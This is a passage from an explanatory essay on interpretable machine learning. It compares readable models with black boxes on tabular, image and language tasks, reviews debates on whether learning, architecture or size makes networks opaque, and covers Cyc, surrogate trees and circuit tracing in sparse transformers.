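American courts already used a commercial score called COMPAS for the same purpose in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Angelino and colleagues, in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), compared CORELS with COMPAS on ten held-out portions of the Florida data, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one portion to another, so the two were about equally accurate.

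The two models tied at modest accuracy, each wrong about a third of the time. Both also wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people, so the readable rules did not remove that disparity.

COMPAS is also an odd comparison to use in an argument about complex learned models. Experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and 130 questions did not make COMPAS more accurate than the short list. Rudin also says that standard machine learning methods and readable ones predict reoffending about equally well, which matters more for the wider claim. The short list also has fewer answers to mistype. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

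### The Rashomon argument

Rudin thinks such ties have a general cause. Breiman noticed that many models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best, say one percentage point. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a readable model.

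Semenova, Rudin and Parr made this more precise in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). Complex models can be pictured as points in a space, with similar models close together. A large Rashomon set may contain whole neighbourhoods of good models. If it does, and simple models are spread densely enough that every neighbourhood of that size includes one, then the set must contain at least one simple model. If it contains several separate neighbourhoods, it must contain several simple models.

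The argument depends on the second supposition, that simple models can closely approximate more complex ones. Curves with few bends can approximate many smooth curves with more bends, but a decision tree with four leaves can't closely approximate most functions of a photograph's pixels. A mathematically simple model may also be unreadable, and researchers who prove that one exists still have to find it.

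The argument also needs a reason to expect a large set of models that perform close to the best, and Semenova and colleagues propose noise as the reason in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). If three in ten otherwise identical borrowers default through bad luck, no model can be right about more than seven in ten of them, however many details it uses. Noise also makes flexible models less reliable on new cases, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs close to the best.

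Analysts usually don't know the size of the Rashomon set in advance. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data. If they score about the same, a simple model may well match them. This is only a correlation, so the analyst still has to find the simple model and test it.

The same reasoning helps explain why trees that imitate neural networks grow so large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that approximating an already chosen model generally does involve a trade-off. An imitating tree has to copy all the network's arbitrary choices, whereas a tree fitted to the lender's records only has to predict repayment as well as the network does.

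### Asthma and pneumonia

Accuracy on past records, the measure used so far, was the wrong one in a case that Rich Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, described to Communications of the ACM. He had worked on a model that estimated whether pneumonia patients were at high or low risk, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. The model had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

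Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had received care faster, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Lipton, retelling the case, notes that using the model to decide who gets treatment would have taken away the aggressive care that made these patients look safe.

A test on held-out patients from the same records could not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received the faster care, so the prediction was correct for them. Someone had to see how the model used asthma and know enough medicine to object. Caruana warns against just deleting the asthma column, since the model can learn the same pattern from other variables correlated with asthma. He prefers to keep as many variables as possible, study what the model does with them, and then decide what to remove.

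Additive models are well suited to this kind of inspection. They give each variable its own curve and add up the results, so a doctor could look at asthma's contribution separately from age's. They are also more flexible than linear models. In Rudin's example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot represent. But a purely additive model could not reproduce the loan tree, because in that tree a guarantor matters only for someone who has missed a payment. Some versions therefore add terms for pairs of variables, which makes them somewhat harder to read.

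### Benchmarks on tables

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. It limited ordinary trees to six levels of questions, or at most 64 leaves, because deeper trees would be too hard to interpret.

The choice of method mattered considerably on the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity. Explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. Small trees did worse, and linear models did worst. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no answers, the boosting machines were only slightly better, and the results of most other methods, including trees, overlapped heavily. The methods that optimized most heavily for small models also took much longer to train.

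All sixteen methods are readable, so any comparison with opaque methods has to come from other benchmarks. For years, boosted trees usually performed best on tabular data. They are long sequences of small trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A person could read any one of these trees but not the sum of hundreds. When the public benchmark *TabArena* (2025) began, the best boosted trees were close behind the best neural networks. RealMLP, a network, had 1,569 Elo points and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, had 1,532, a gap within the margin of error.

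Tabular foundation models have since moved well ahead. These are networks that developers train in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. The user supplies the past records along with a new case, and the network predicts the answer without further training. In the TabArena results that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular had 1,957 points and LightGBM 1,411. (The field of competitors has changed, so the scores from the two years are not directly comparable.)

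Elo points don't show how large the differences in accuracy are, so Cheng and colleagues also report a measure called improvability, which is roughly the share of a method's error that someone could have avoided by using the best method for each dataset. Lower is better. These are some results from BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, with each method except Kumo-Tabular in its tuned and combined version:

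| Method | Predicting quantities (44 datasets) | Predicting categories (98 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 9.1% | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 14.4% | 27.6% |
| Linear model | 24.5% | 31.0% |

The pattern resembles the one Billa and colleagues found. Linear models are far behind boosted trees at predicting quantities but much closer at choosing categories. In the second column, the gap between boosted trees and the foundation model is about as large as the gap between linear models and boosted trees.

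In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. That claim is now hard to defend for tables in general, although it may still hold for the noisiest ones. An average over 142 datasets can hide many ties, and even a clear win may be small in absolute terms. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, while XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, averaged 0.828.

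BeyondArena's leaderboards include neither small optimised trees nor explainable boosting machines, the models Rudin would recommend. The linear models in the table are a poor substitute, so the results probably overstate how much less accurate readable models are. Measuring the overstatement would require running the missing models on the same datasets.

### Images and language

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree to classify handwritten digits. In a soft tree, each internal node computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and turns it into a probability of going left or right. Each leaf holds a probability for every digit. Because small changes to the weights change the output smoothly, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once.

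"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) compares a decision tree with a neural network at recognizing handwritten digits. The tree, which had eight levels, got at most 94.45% of test images right, while the network got 99.21%. Training a tree on a mixture of the correct answers and the network's predictions, which carry extra information, such as that a certain 4 looks rather like a 9, raised accuracy to 96.76%. The improved tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network.

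The tree wasn't especially readable either. A person can follow an image through eight questions, but each question uses 784 pixels, and the full tree has about 200,000 weights. By Lipton's definitions, the path is short but its parts have little obvious meaning. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike the lender's columns, which people had given meanings.

Later work on images has mostly tried to make part of a network readable. Rudin describes networks with an extra layer that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the head and throat to those of known clay-colored sparrows, then add up the weighted similarities. These comparisons determine the answer, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. However, an ordinary deep network still computes the features that make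 two bird heads count as similar, so a viewer can see which parts matched but not fully why.

Rudin's theory predicts that readable models will have more difficulty matching complex ones on images, because images contain little of the noise on which the Rashomon argument relies. Credit data is noisy because two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes, while a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. A more complex model can therefore keep gaining accuracy on images long after a credit model would have reached its limit. The same applies to much of language, where nobody has produced a fully readable model that performs anywhere near as well as current language models. Training networks so that most of their weights are zero makes parts of them easier to trace, but requires far more computation for the same performance.

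A readable model is likely to lose little accuracy when the data is a noisy table with meaningful columns and the answer is yes or no, as in many decisions about credit and reoffending. The loss tends to be larger when the model predicts a quantity, especially if the only readable candidates are linear models or short trees. The builder can measure the loss on a particular table by fitting both a readable model and a black box. Rudin has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were.

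## Whether learning, neural networks or size causes opacity

Unlike the lender's tree, a large trained network was learned from data rather than written by hand, consists of weights instead of questions, and is far bigger. People who call such a network a black box often don't say which of these differences makes it opaque, although the remedy depends on it. If the problem is neural networks, engineers should train a different kind of model. If the problem is learning, they should write more of the logic by hand. If the problem is size, neither change will help much.

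### A bank that does not record race

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank whose machine learning algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging that the algorithm discriminates by race. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When someone submits applications from ten people whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

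Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, this happens. They consider decision trees and Bayesian networks much easier to inspect. (A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable.) An auditor who inspected a decision tree or Bayesian network might discover that the algorithm uses addresses, and so picks out people who were born in or once lived in very poor areas.

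All these systems learn from data, so learning alone can't explain the difference in opacity. A tree is easier to understand because ID3 and similar programs build it only from questions about columns in the bank's file, and the clerks who filled in those columns knew what they meant. An auditor who finds a question about previous addresses near the top of the tree understands it immediately, though she still has to know who lives in those districts. A network's hidden units compute new quantities that nobody has named, such as half of one column plus a tenth of another.

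The case is imaginary, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim only that a tree may help. The auditor also has to find the relevant question, which gets harder as the system grows. MIRI raised this problem by comparing a logical system of 200 rules with a Bayesian network of 200 nodes. The rules might be easier to inspect, but it is less clear whether they still would be with 100,000 of each. People can query a Bayesian network for the probability of a particular event, which a set of logical rules may not allow.

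Reading 100,000 rules at one a minute would take about ten months of full-time work. That is feasible, but in a logical system the conclusion of one rule can trigger another, so the reader also has to consider combinations. There are about five billion pairs, and checking them at the same speed would take more than 9,000 years of nonstop work.

MIRI adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes may be no easier to understand than a large neural network if its nodes don't match familiar concepts. If so, small textbook examples may be readable mainly because someone chose familiar concepts for their nodes.

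### The argument from labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, makes a full argument out of this suspicion. He starts with a well-known causal diagram. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks perfectly readable, but the same arrows and the same mathematics could describe how someone sleeps:

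| Pavement | Sleep | Labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Season | k7 |
| Sprinkler | Room temperature | q2 |
| Rain | Exercise | v9 |
| Wet pavement | Quality of sleep | b4 |
| Slippery pavement | Next day's productivity | m1 |

The names make no difference to the calculation, so a program could use the last column instead. Someone who saw only that column would have to work out what b4 stands for. Wentworth thinks interpretability is this task of connecting a system's internal parts to things in the world. In a neural network, this might mean finding a unit that reliably responds to trees. In a causal diagram, it would mean ignoring the printed names and establishing which node actually tracks trees. He sees no reason to think people are better at one than the other, and concludes that deep learning is no less interpretable than logic or probability. He even suggests we may be lucky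 that neural networks are winning, because nobody assumes they understand a unit that has no label.

The bank made the kind of mistake he worries about when it assumed that the algorithm could not discriminate by race because there was no column called "race". The label "previous address" was accurate, but it didn't show that the column also carried some information about race. Labels also go out of date. If the lender's clerks start to record a payment as missed after one day instead of thirty, the wording of the loan tree's question will stay the same, but the answers will mean something different.

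Wentworth is right that names don't affect the computation. If someone swapped "missed a payment" and "guarantor" in a printout of the loan tree, the program would make the same decisions, but every reader would misunderstand them. His definition of interpretability is harder to accept, because people can learn a good deal from structure alone. Without labels, the diagram still shows that k7 affects b4 only through q2 and v9, so anyone who knows those two values can ignore k7 when working out b4. Someone with an unlabelled loan tree could follow each path and see that every decision depends on only two of the three answers. An ordinary trained network offers few such shortcuts, because most units take input from every unit in the previous layer.

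People who replied to Wentworth found other gaps. One of them supposed that a task takes N unlabelled parameters with deep learning and a much smaller number, M, with a probabilistic model. The probabilistic model is clearly easier to understand if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but neither model is readable if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. If it took an hour to identify each parameter, the small probabilistic model would take a day's work and the small deep learning model two and a half years. The large models would take 500 million and 500 billion working years. This commenter thought a more defensible title would have been that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

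Another reply concerned what a system can do with its parts. A Bayesian network produces answers through an inference algorithm that people chose and understand. If researchers discovered that a trained neural network was running that algorithm on an enormous Bayesian network stored in its weights, they would count this as great progress, even if the Bayesian network itself remained unreadable. Engineers who use Bayesian networks directly already know which algorithm is running, so they have fewer kinds of dangerous computation to look for. Another participant partly agreed, but pointed out that a Bayesian network without its inference algorithm has basically the same structure as a neural network.

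The most direct objection was that Wentworth had answered a claim few people make. When people call deep learning uninterpretable, they mean trained networks. A designer can make a readable network by choosing the meaning of every unit in advance, as in the threshold version of the loan tree. The sprinkler diagram is likewise readable because someone chose its variables. On this view, opacity comes mainly from learning, not from the use of a neural network.

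Systems can differ in how much they learn, though. Engineers can train each component to do a job that people have defined, or train the whole system at once and let each component end up doing whatever reduces the error. One commenter expected the first kind of system to stay manageable at larger sizes, though possibly with a big loss of performance. Even then, a probabilistic model that learned its contents would differ from a neural network mainly in degree.

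### The argument from subject matter

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) thinks that people blame neural networks for being hard to understand when the difficulty lies in what the networks have learned. The matrices are the blocks of numbers that hold a network's weights. One example in the essay measures 4,096 by 512 by 1,024, or over two billion numbers. Yet researchers have found parts they can interpret, such as units that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and have altered a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

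Most of a large language model remains unexplained, which 1a3orn attributes to the breadth of its subject matter. The model has learned to predict human writing, and people write about nearly everything, real or imagined. Any other learned model that predicted text equally well would have to represent just as much, so 1a3orn predicts that it would be very hard to interpret at first.

Two further claims support this prediction. The first is that every known generally intelligent system consists of huge numbers of simple connected units, although engineers spent decades trying to build one another way. The second is 1a3orn's view that matrices are the easiest of these systems to study. Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight exactly, whereas the neurons in a brain fire at different moments and measuring the strength of even one connection can be a major undertaking.

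But 1a3orn compares learned models only with other learned models, so the argument can't show whether learning is part of the problem. If a vast team of programmers had written ChatGPT by hand in Python, nobody could read the whole program. But someone who wanted to know why it describes tyres as black could search for "tyre", find the relevant function, read the comments and perhaps ask the author. The program would be easier to understand than the real ChatGPT, even though it covered the same subjects.

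Nobody knows how to write such a program, but people have written large models of narrower subjects. A commenter on Wentworth's post mentioned the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which produces images, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. These may be too complex for any one person to understand fully, but people can still write and improve them.

An opponent in the same discussion doubted that this would work for everything. A program that covered the whole world would need to know the usual colour of tyres, clothing etiquette, and which inequality to try in a certain kind of maths problem. It might be a billion times more complicated than existing programs that learn readable models of handwritten characters, and nobody knows how to find good names for all its parts.

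The video game Breakout allows a fairer comparison, because both systems are neural networks playing the same game. The network that GPT-6 Astra wrote used far fewer connections than a trained one, so the subject matter doesn't determine how readable a network will be. The argument that opacity comes from the subject matter is most convincing for tasks like recognising handwritten digits, where Astra's written networks did badly and the system has to learn what people can't write down.

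### Typing in the facts or learning them

Yudkowsky has often suggested that AI developers should look for something more readable than giant matrices. In the discussion under Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked what the alternative could be, and whether its source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black".

Byrnes argues that if the code contained facts about the world, it would be horribly long and complicated, because the world is. For example, there are many kinds of tyre, some aren't black, and black ones look brown when they are muddy. If the code didn't contain such facts, it would have to define a learning algorithm that finds them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a language model that Yudkowsky already considered inscrutable.

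This dilemma applies only to systems that need a great many facts, so it doesn't apply to the loan tree. It also leaves out two possibilities. A vast program may still be readable in the parts that matter for a given answer, and a learning algorithm might store what it learns in a format that people understand. The Cyc project offers evidence about the first possibility because its staff tried to type in the facts.

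### Forty years of common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down the common sense that other computer programs lacked. Books rarely state it because writers assume that readers already have it. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and noted that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff worked. They took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's knowledge. In a sentence about a horse entering a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head belongs to the horse, because barns don't have heads. The staff made each fact as general as they could ("animals have heads"), translated it into formal logic and checked it by hand.

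Cyc's staff used general rules to avoid typing many specific ones. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would have taken around 100 million rules. Instead, the staff connected Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule telling it to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

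Even so, Byrnes was right that a program like Cyc would be vast. Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements and took 2,000 person-years of work. Liu's *Cyc* puts the totals at 30 million rules and $200 million, or about $7 a rule.

Cyc contains tens of millions of statements but can still produce a decision path that a person can follow, so it did not become inscrutable in the way that a neural network is. Lenat and Marcus illustrate its reasoning with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The relevant rules include that people love their children, that a daughter is one of a person's children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction.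 These steps also serve as the explanation. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc keeps a complete record of each such argument, with the source of every fact and rule in it.

However, following the path may not be enough to judge the answer, because most of the rules are only usually true. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, only about 37% of hundred-step arguments would be right throughout, so an auditor might find every step reasonable and still accept a false conclusion.

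Cyc as a whole was also more complicated than its rules. General logical reasoning was far too slow, so the staff added special-purpose reasoners, such as one that solves quadratic equations. Cyc had 20 reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023, and some of them used their own duplicate versions of the knowledge. The staff also relied on software to tell them when a new statement seemed to contradict one already in Cyc. Outsiders could inspect less of Cyc than the staff could, because the system is closed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception as lukewarm and suggests that this may be why.

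Public tests of Cyc are rare. In 2002, Cycorp, Lenat's company, joined two other teams in the Halo Pilot, an experiment in encoding 70 pages of chemistry so that programs could answer questions from a first-year college-level exam. The encoding cost about $10,000 a page, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. The three programs answered 30% to 50% of the questions correctly. Three chemists graded the answers and the explanations separately, and all three ranked the system built by the University of Texas and its partners first, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*. The chemists found some explanations better than others even though every team had written its knowledge down explicitly, so a complete record of the reasoning doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

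By 2016, a company called Lucid was selling applications of Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find patients for clinical studies and give its reasons for choosing them. But Lenat had predicted that Cyc, once it knew enough, would learn by reading and carry out its own scientific experiments. Liu writes in the abstract reprinted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) that this breakthrough never came. Liu is a harsh critic, and Cycorp's secrecy makes Cyc's abilities hard to judge, but nobody has produced good evidence that it came close to general intelligence.

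Cyc shows that people can write an enormous set of rules and still trace individual answers. But Cyc never had the abilities of a modern language model, so it isn't evidence that a hand-written system with those abilities would be equally traceable.

### Restricting how systems are built

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but saw how to encode it as a further question. On that question, people who still hope for a readable alternative to neural networks can want control over the format in which a machine learns facts, even if they accept that nobody will type them all in.

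One argument draws on computer security. Engineers who need a secure program usually restrict how people may write it, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. For example, a program might take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number, although the program fits on two lines. If a programming language allows only loops with a fixed maximum number of repetitions, every program written in it is guaranteed to stop.

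A learning algorithm can also be limited to producing a known kind of structure. ID3 builds only decision trees that test named columns, so people know what kind of thing it will produce before they see any data. Researchers impose a looser restriction when they train transformers to keep most of their weights at zero. A more ambitious learning algorithm might store each concept as a separate entry, listing the conditions under which it applies and the tasks that use it. Even with a billion entries, an inspector would know what kind of thing an entry was and what the program could do with it.

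This answers Byrnes, since the facts would be learned but their format would be known. Wentworth's problem would remain, because someone would still have to establish what entry 48,112 refers to. No one has yet built a learner of this kind that performs like a language model. Language models have no separate store of concepts and mix their knowledge with their decision-making in the same weights.

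Restrictions can be useful even when much of a system remains unreadable. In the discussion under Wyeth's essay, one commenter noted that suitable limits on a system's probabilities would keep a tiny chance of an enormous payoff from dominating its decisions. The commenter also warned that blocking one kind of failure doesn't make a system safe, and that understanding a system may only mean knowing how it will go wrong.

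### How readable learners become unreadable

Wyeth suspects that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would eventually look like noise as it learned and modified itself. His example is the transformer, whose training procedure is fairly simple but produces a very complicated language model. He describes his essay as intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

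The most relevant mathematical result is Shane Legg's 2006 proof that a program able to learn complex patterns must itself be complex. Here, the complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a simple predictor might guess 0 first, then always guess that the next digit will repeat the last one. Running it and writing down the opposite of each guess produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a string the predictor gets wrong every time. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the same method would produce a different string that defeats it.

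The program that writes the defeating string consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so

complexity of the string ≤ complexity of the predictor + c

where c is a small constant. If a predictor can learn every string with a complexity of up to n, its own complexity must therefore be greater than n − c. A short training program doesn't escape this limit. It can end up with a powerful predictor only by taking in a lot of information from its data, and the trained model then contains that information.

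Wyeth also draws on data compression. A compressed text file looks random because compression removes every pattern that could make it shorter. If understanding the world amounts to compressing information about it, a system with a very deep understanding might look equally random to anyone who couldn't decode it. He also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them has a much faster alternative. A learner that kept improving might therefore never reach a neat final design.

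These results support a narrower conclusion than Wyeth's title suggests. Legg's theorem limits how short a good predictor can be, but a long program may still be readable. Cyc, for example, has millions of rules, and each has an English translation. The point about compression would apply fully only to a system with no redundancy left, and there is no reason to think trained networks are close to that. A designer could also accept a somewhat longer program so that people could follow it.

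His conclusion about safety holds up better. A short, elegant learning algorithm gives little reassurance if nobody can predict what it will become, so its designers would need to show that it keeps the properties they care about as it learns. He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms.

### Author, form and size

The loan records show that a model's form can affect how easy it is to understand when everything else is nearly equal. ID3 and gradient descent learned from the same ten rows and both produced tiny models, but only the tree uses tests that a loan officer would recognise. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's advice is therefore right for data of this kind. It helps much less with images, as Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits showed, because a tree's tests are meaningful only if its inputs are.

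The best evidence on the effect of authorship is the compiled transformer that sorts numbers. A little training made its designers' labels inaccurate, although it was still a transformer, did the same job and became slightly more compact. The labels' loss of accuracy therefore can't be explained by the architecture, the task or an increase in size. This gives some support to the commenters who told Wentworth that the important word was "learning".

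Cyc is too large for anyone to understand as a whole, but a person can still follow one of its answers because the staff wrote every rule in terms they understood. In a system without such terms, each additional part is one more thing that somebody has to identify, so size makes the effects of learning much worse.

The causes are harder to separate in the most capable systems. Today's leading language models are all learned, all neural networks and all enormous, and nobody has a differently built system of similar ability to compare them with. Cyc's failure fits 1a3orn's prediction that such a system would be no easier to understand, but Cyc may have failed for other reasons, such as its slow logic.

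The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example doesn't have to wait for an answer, because its algorithm only has to predict whether people will repay their mortgages, using columns that its own staff named. If the bank chose a neural network anyway and couldn't explain a refusal, it could not blame the complexity of the world.

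## Tracing one decision through a trained network

To explain a refusal, the bank would need the decision path behind it. A logic tree provides one automatically, because the program runs only the tests on a single branch. A network computes every unit for every applicant, and most units contribute something to the output. A refusal might be the sum of 600 contributions, the largest of which is 2% of the total.

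Researchers therefore have to construct a path by picking out a small part of the network, called a circuit, and claiming that it carries out the behaviour. The claim needs a test because plausible circuit diagrams are easy to draw.

### Keeping and removing parts

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating, or switching off, parts of the network. They first ablate everything outside the circuit, and if the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient to produce it. They then ablate only the circuit, and if the behaviour disappears, the circuit is necessary. Ablating a unit usually means fixing it at its average value, because setting it to zero may disrupt the parts of the network that rely on it.

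The loan network with hand-chosen weights is small enough to test on paper:

default = ReLU(missed payment − guarantor) + ReLU(large repayment − missed payment)

We call the first unit C and the second D. Over the ten past borrowers, C averages 0.3 and D averages 0.1. The lender refuses anyone whose output is above 0.5. Someone might claim that C alone separates borrower 7, who had missed a payment but had a guarantor, from borrower 8, who had also missed one but had no guarantor.

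| | Borrower 7 | Borrower 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 |
| Keep C, fix D at 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Fix C at 0.3, keep D | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With only C working, the lender still approves borrower 7 and refuses borrower 8. Without C, the two borrowers get the same output, so C passes both halves of the test.

Averages can make the test too easy, though. D equals 1 for borrower 6, and if we give D that value for borrower 7 instead of 0.1, borrower 7's output rises to 1 and the lender refuses a good customer. So D matters here, because it has to stay near zero. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, would expose the problem because it replaces each supposedly irrelevant part with values that part takes on other inputs.

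### Imitating the network with a tree

An older approach fits a readable imitation, called a surrogate model, to a network's answers without examining the network's internals. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that uses a decision tree as the surrogate.

TREPAN starts with the network's training examples but replaces the correct answers with the network's own. It then grows a decision tree much as ID3 does. ID3 runs short of examples towards the bottom of a tree, but TREPAN can generate new cases that fit the branch and run them through the network. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. Some questions take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which lets a short tree express more.

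The measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share in which the answer is correct. Craven and Shavlik tested both on four datasets, and also ran C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, directly on the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
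| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions. On the protein-coding data, C4.5 used 155 questions and was slightly less accurate, so imitating a network was a good way to get a small tree.

Auditing a network through a decision tree that imitates it is risky, even if the tree has high fidelity, meaning that it usually makes the same decision as the network. Suppose a bank's network refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. A tree that approves everyone without asking any questions has 95% fidelity, but it is wrong about every refusal.

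A more plausible surrogate tree can fail in the same way. Suppose instead that the network refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, 150 for missed payments and 50 because they once lived in a particular poor district. The tree doesn't use addresses, so it wrongly predicts that those 50 were approved, but it gets everyone else right. It agrees with the network on 950 applicants, which is again 95%. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would find that the tree contains no test for address and might clear the bank, even though the network refused people because of where they had lived.

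TREPAN's method makes this kind of error more likely. It decides which branch to extend next by calculating

priority = share of cases reaching the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

TREPAN first expands the branch with the highest score, which is the share of applicants in the branch multiplied by the fraction it gets wrong. A branch that holds 5% of applicants and gets all of them wrong scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A branch that holds 60% and gets a tenth of them wrong scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so TREPAN expands it first. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 questions, and a tree can reach that cap before TREPAN gets to the smaller branch. The auditor can check for this problem by measuring fidelity on the group she cares about. In this example, fidelity on the 5% group is zero.

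Even perfect fidelity would show only that the outputs match. If everyone from the poor district used the same bank branch, a tree that tested for that branch would agree with the network every time, even if the network was using the address instead. The tree's path shows how a decision was made only if the bank uses the tree to make it.

### Training a network to have short paths

A path through a network is easier to find if each unit has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers this way at OpenAI. After each training step, their program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Spreading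 one concept over many units would use up many of the few connections available.

The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must work out from earlier lines whether a variable holds a set or a string.

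To find the circuit for a task, a pruning program gives each node an on/off switch. A node is a very small part of the network, such as one neuron or one channel through which an attention head receives information. The program uses gradient descent to reduce both the model's errors and the number of active nodes, and it holds each node it turns off at that node's average value over the training text. It searches for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

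Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Deleting only these circuits from the sparse models badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits passed both halves of the test. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits.

### Closing a string

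Small circuits may still be unreadable, so Gao and colleagues spent about a day studying each of three, which they chose because they looked simple. The clearest was the one that closes strings. A programmer would write something like this:

```
Find the quotation mark that opened the string.
If it is double, close the string with a double mark.
Otherwise, close the string with a single mark.
```

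The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, an edge being a nonzero weight between two nodes. It does the same job as follows:

| Written rule | Traced circuit |
|---|---|
| Find the opening mark | One neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark. A later attention head uses this signal to select the mark's position. |
| Check which kind it is | Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention head copies this value to the end of the string. |
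| Print the matching mark | A positive value favours the double mark and a negative value favours the single mark. |

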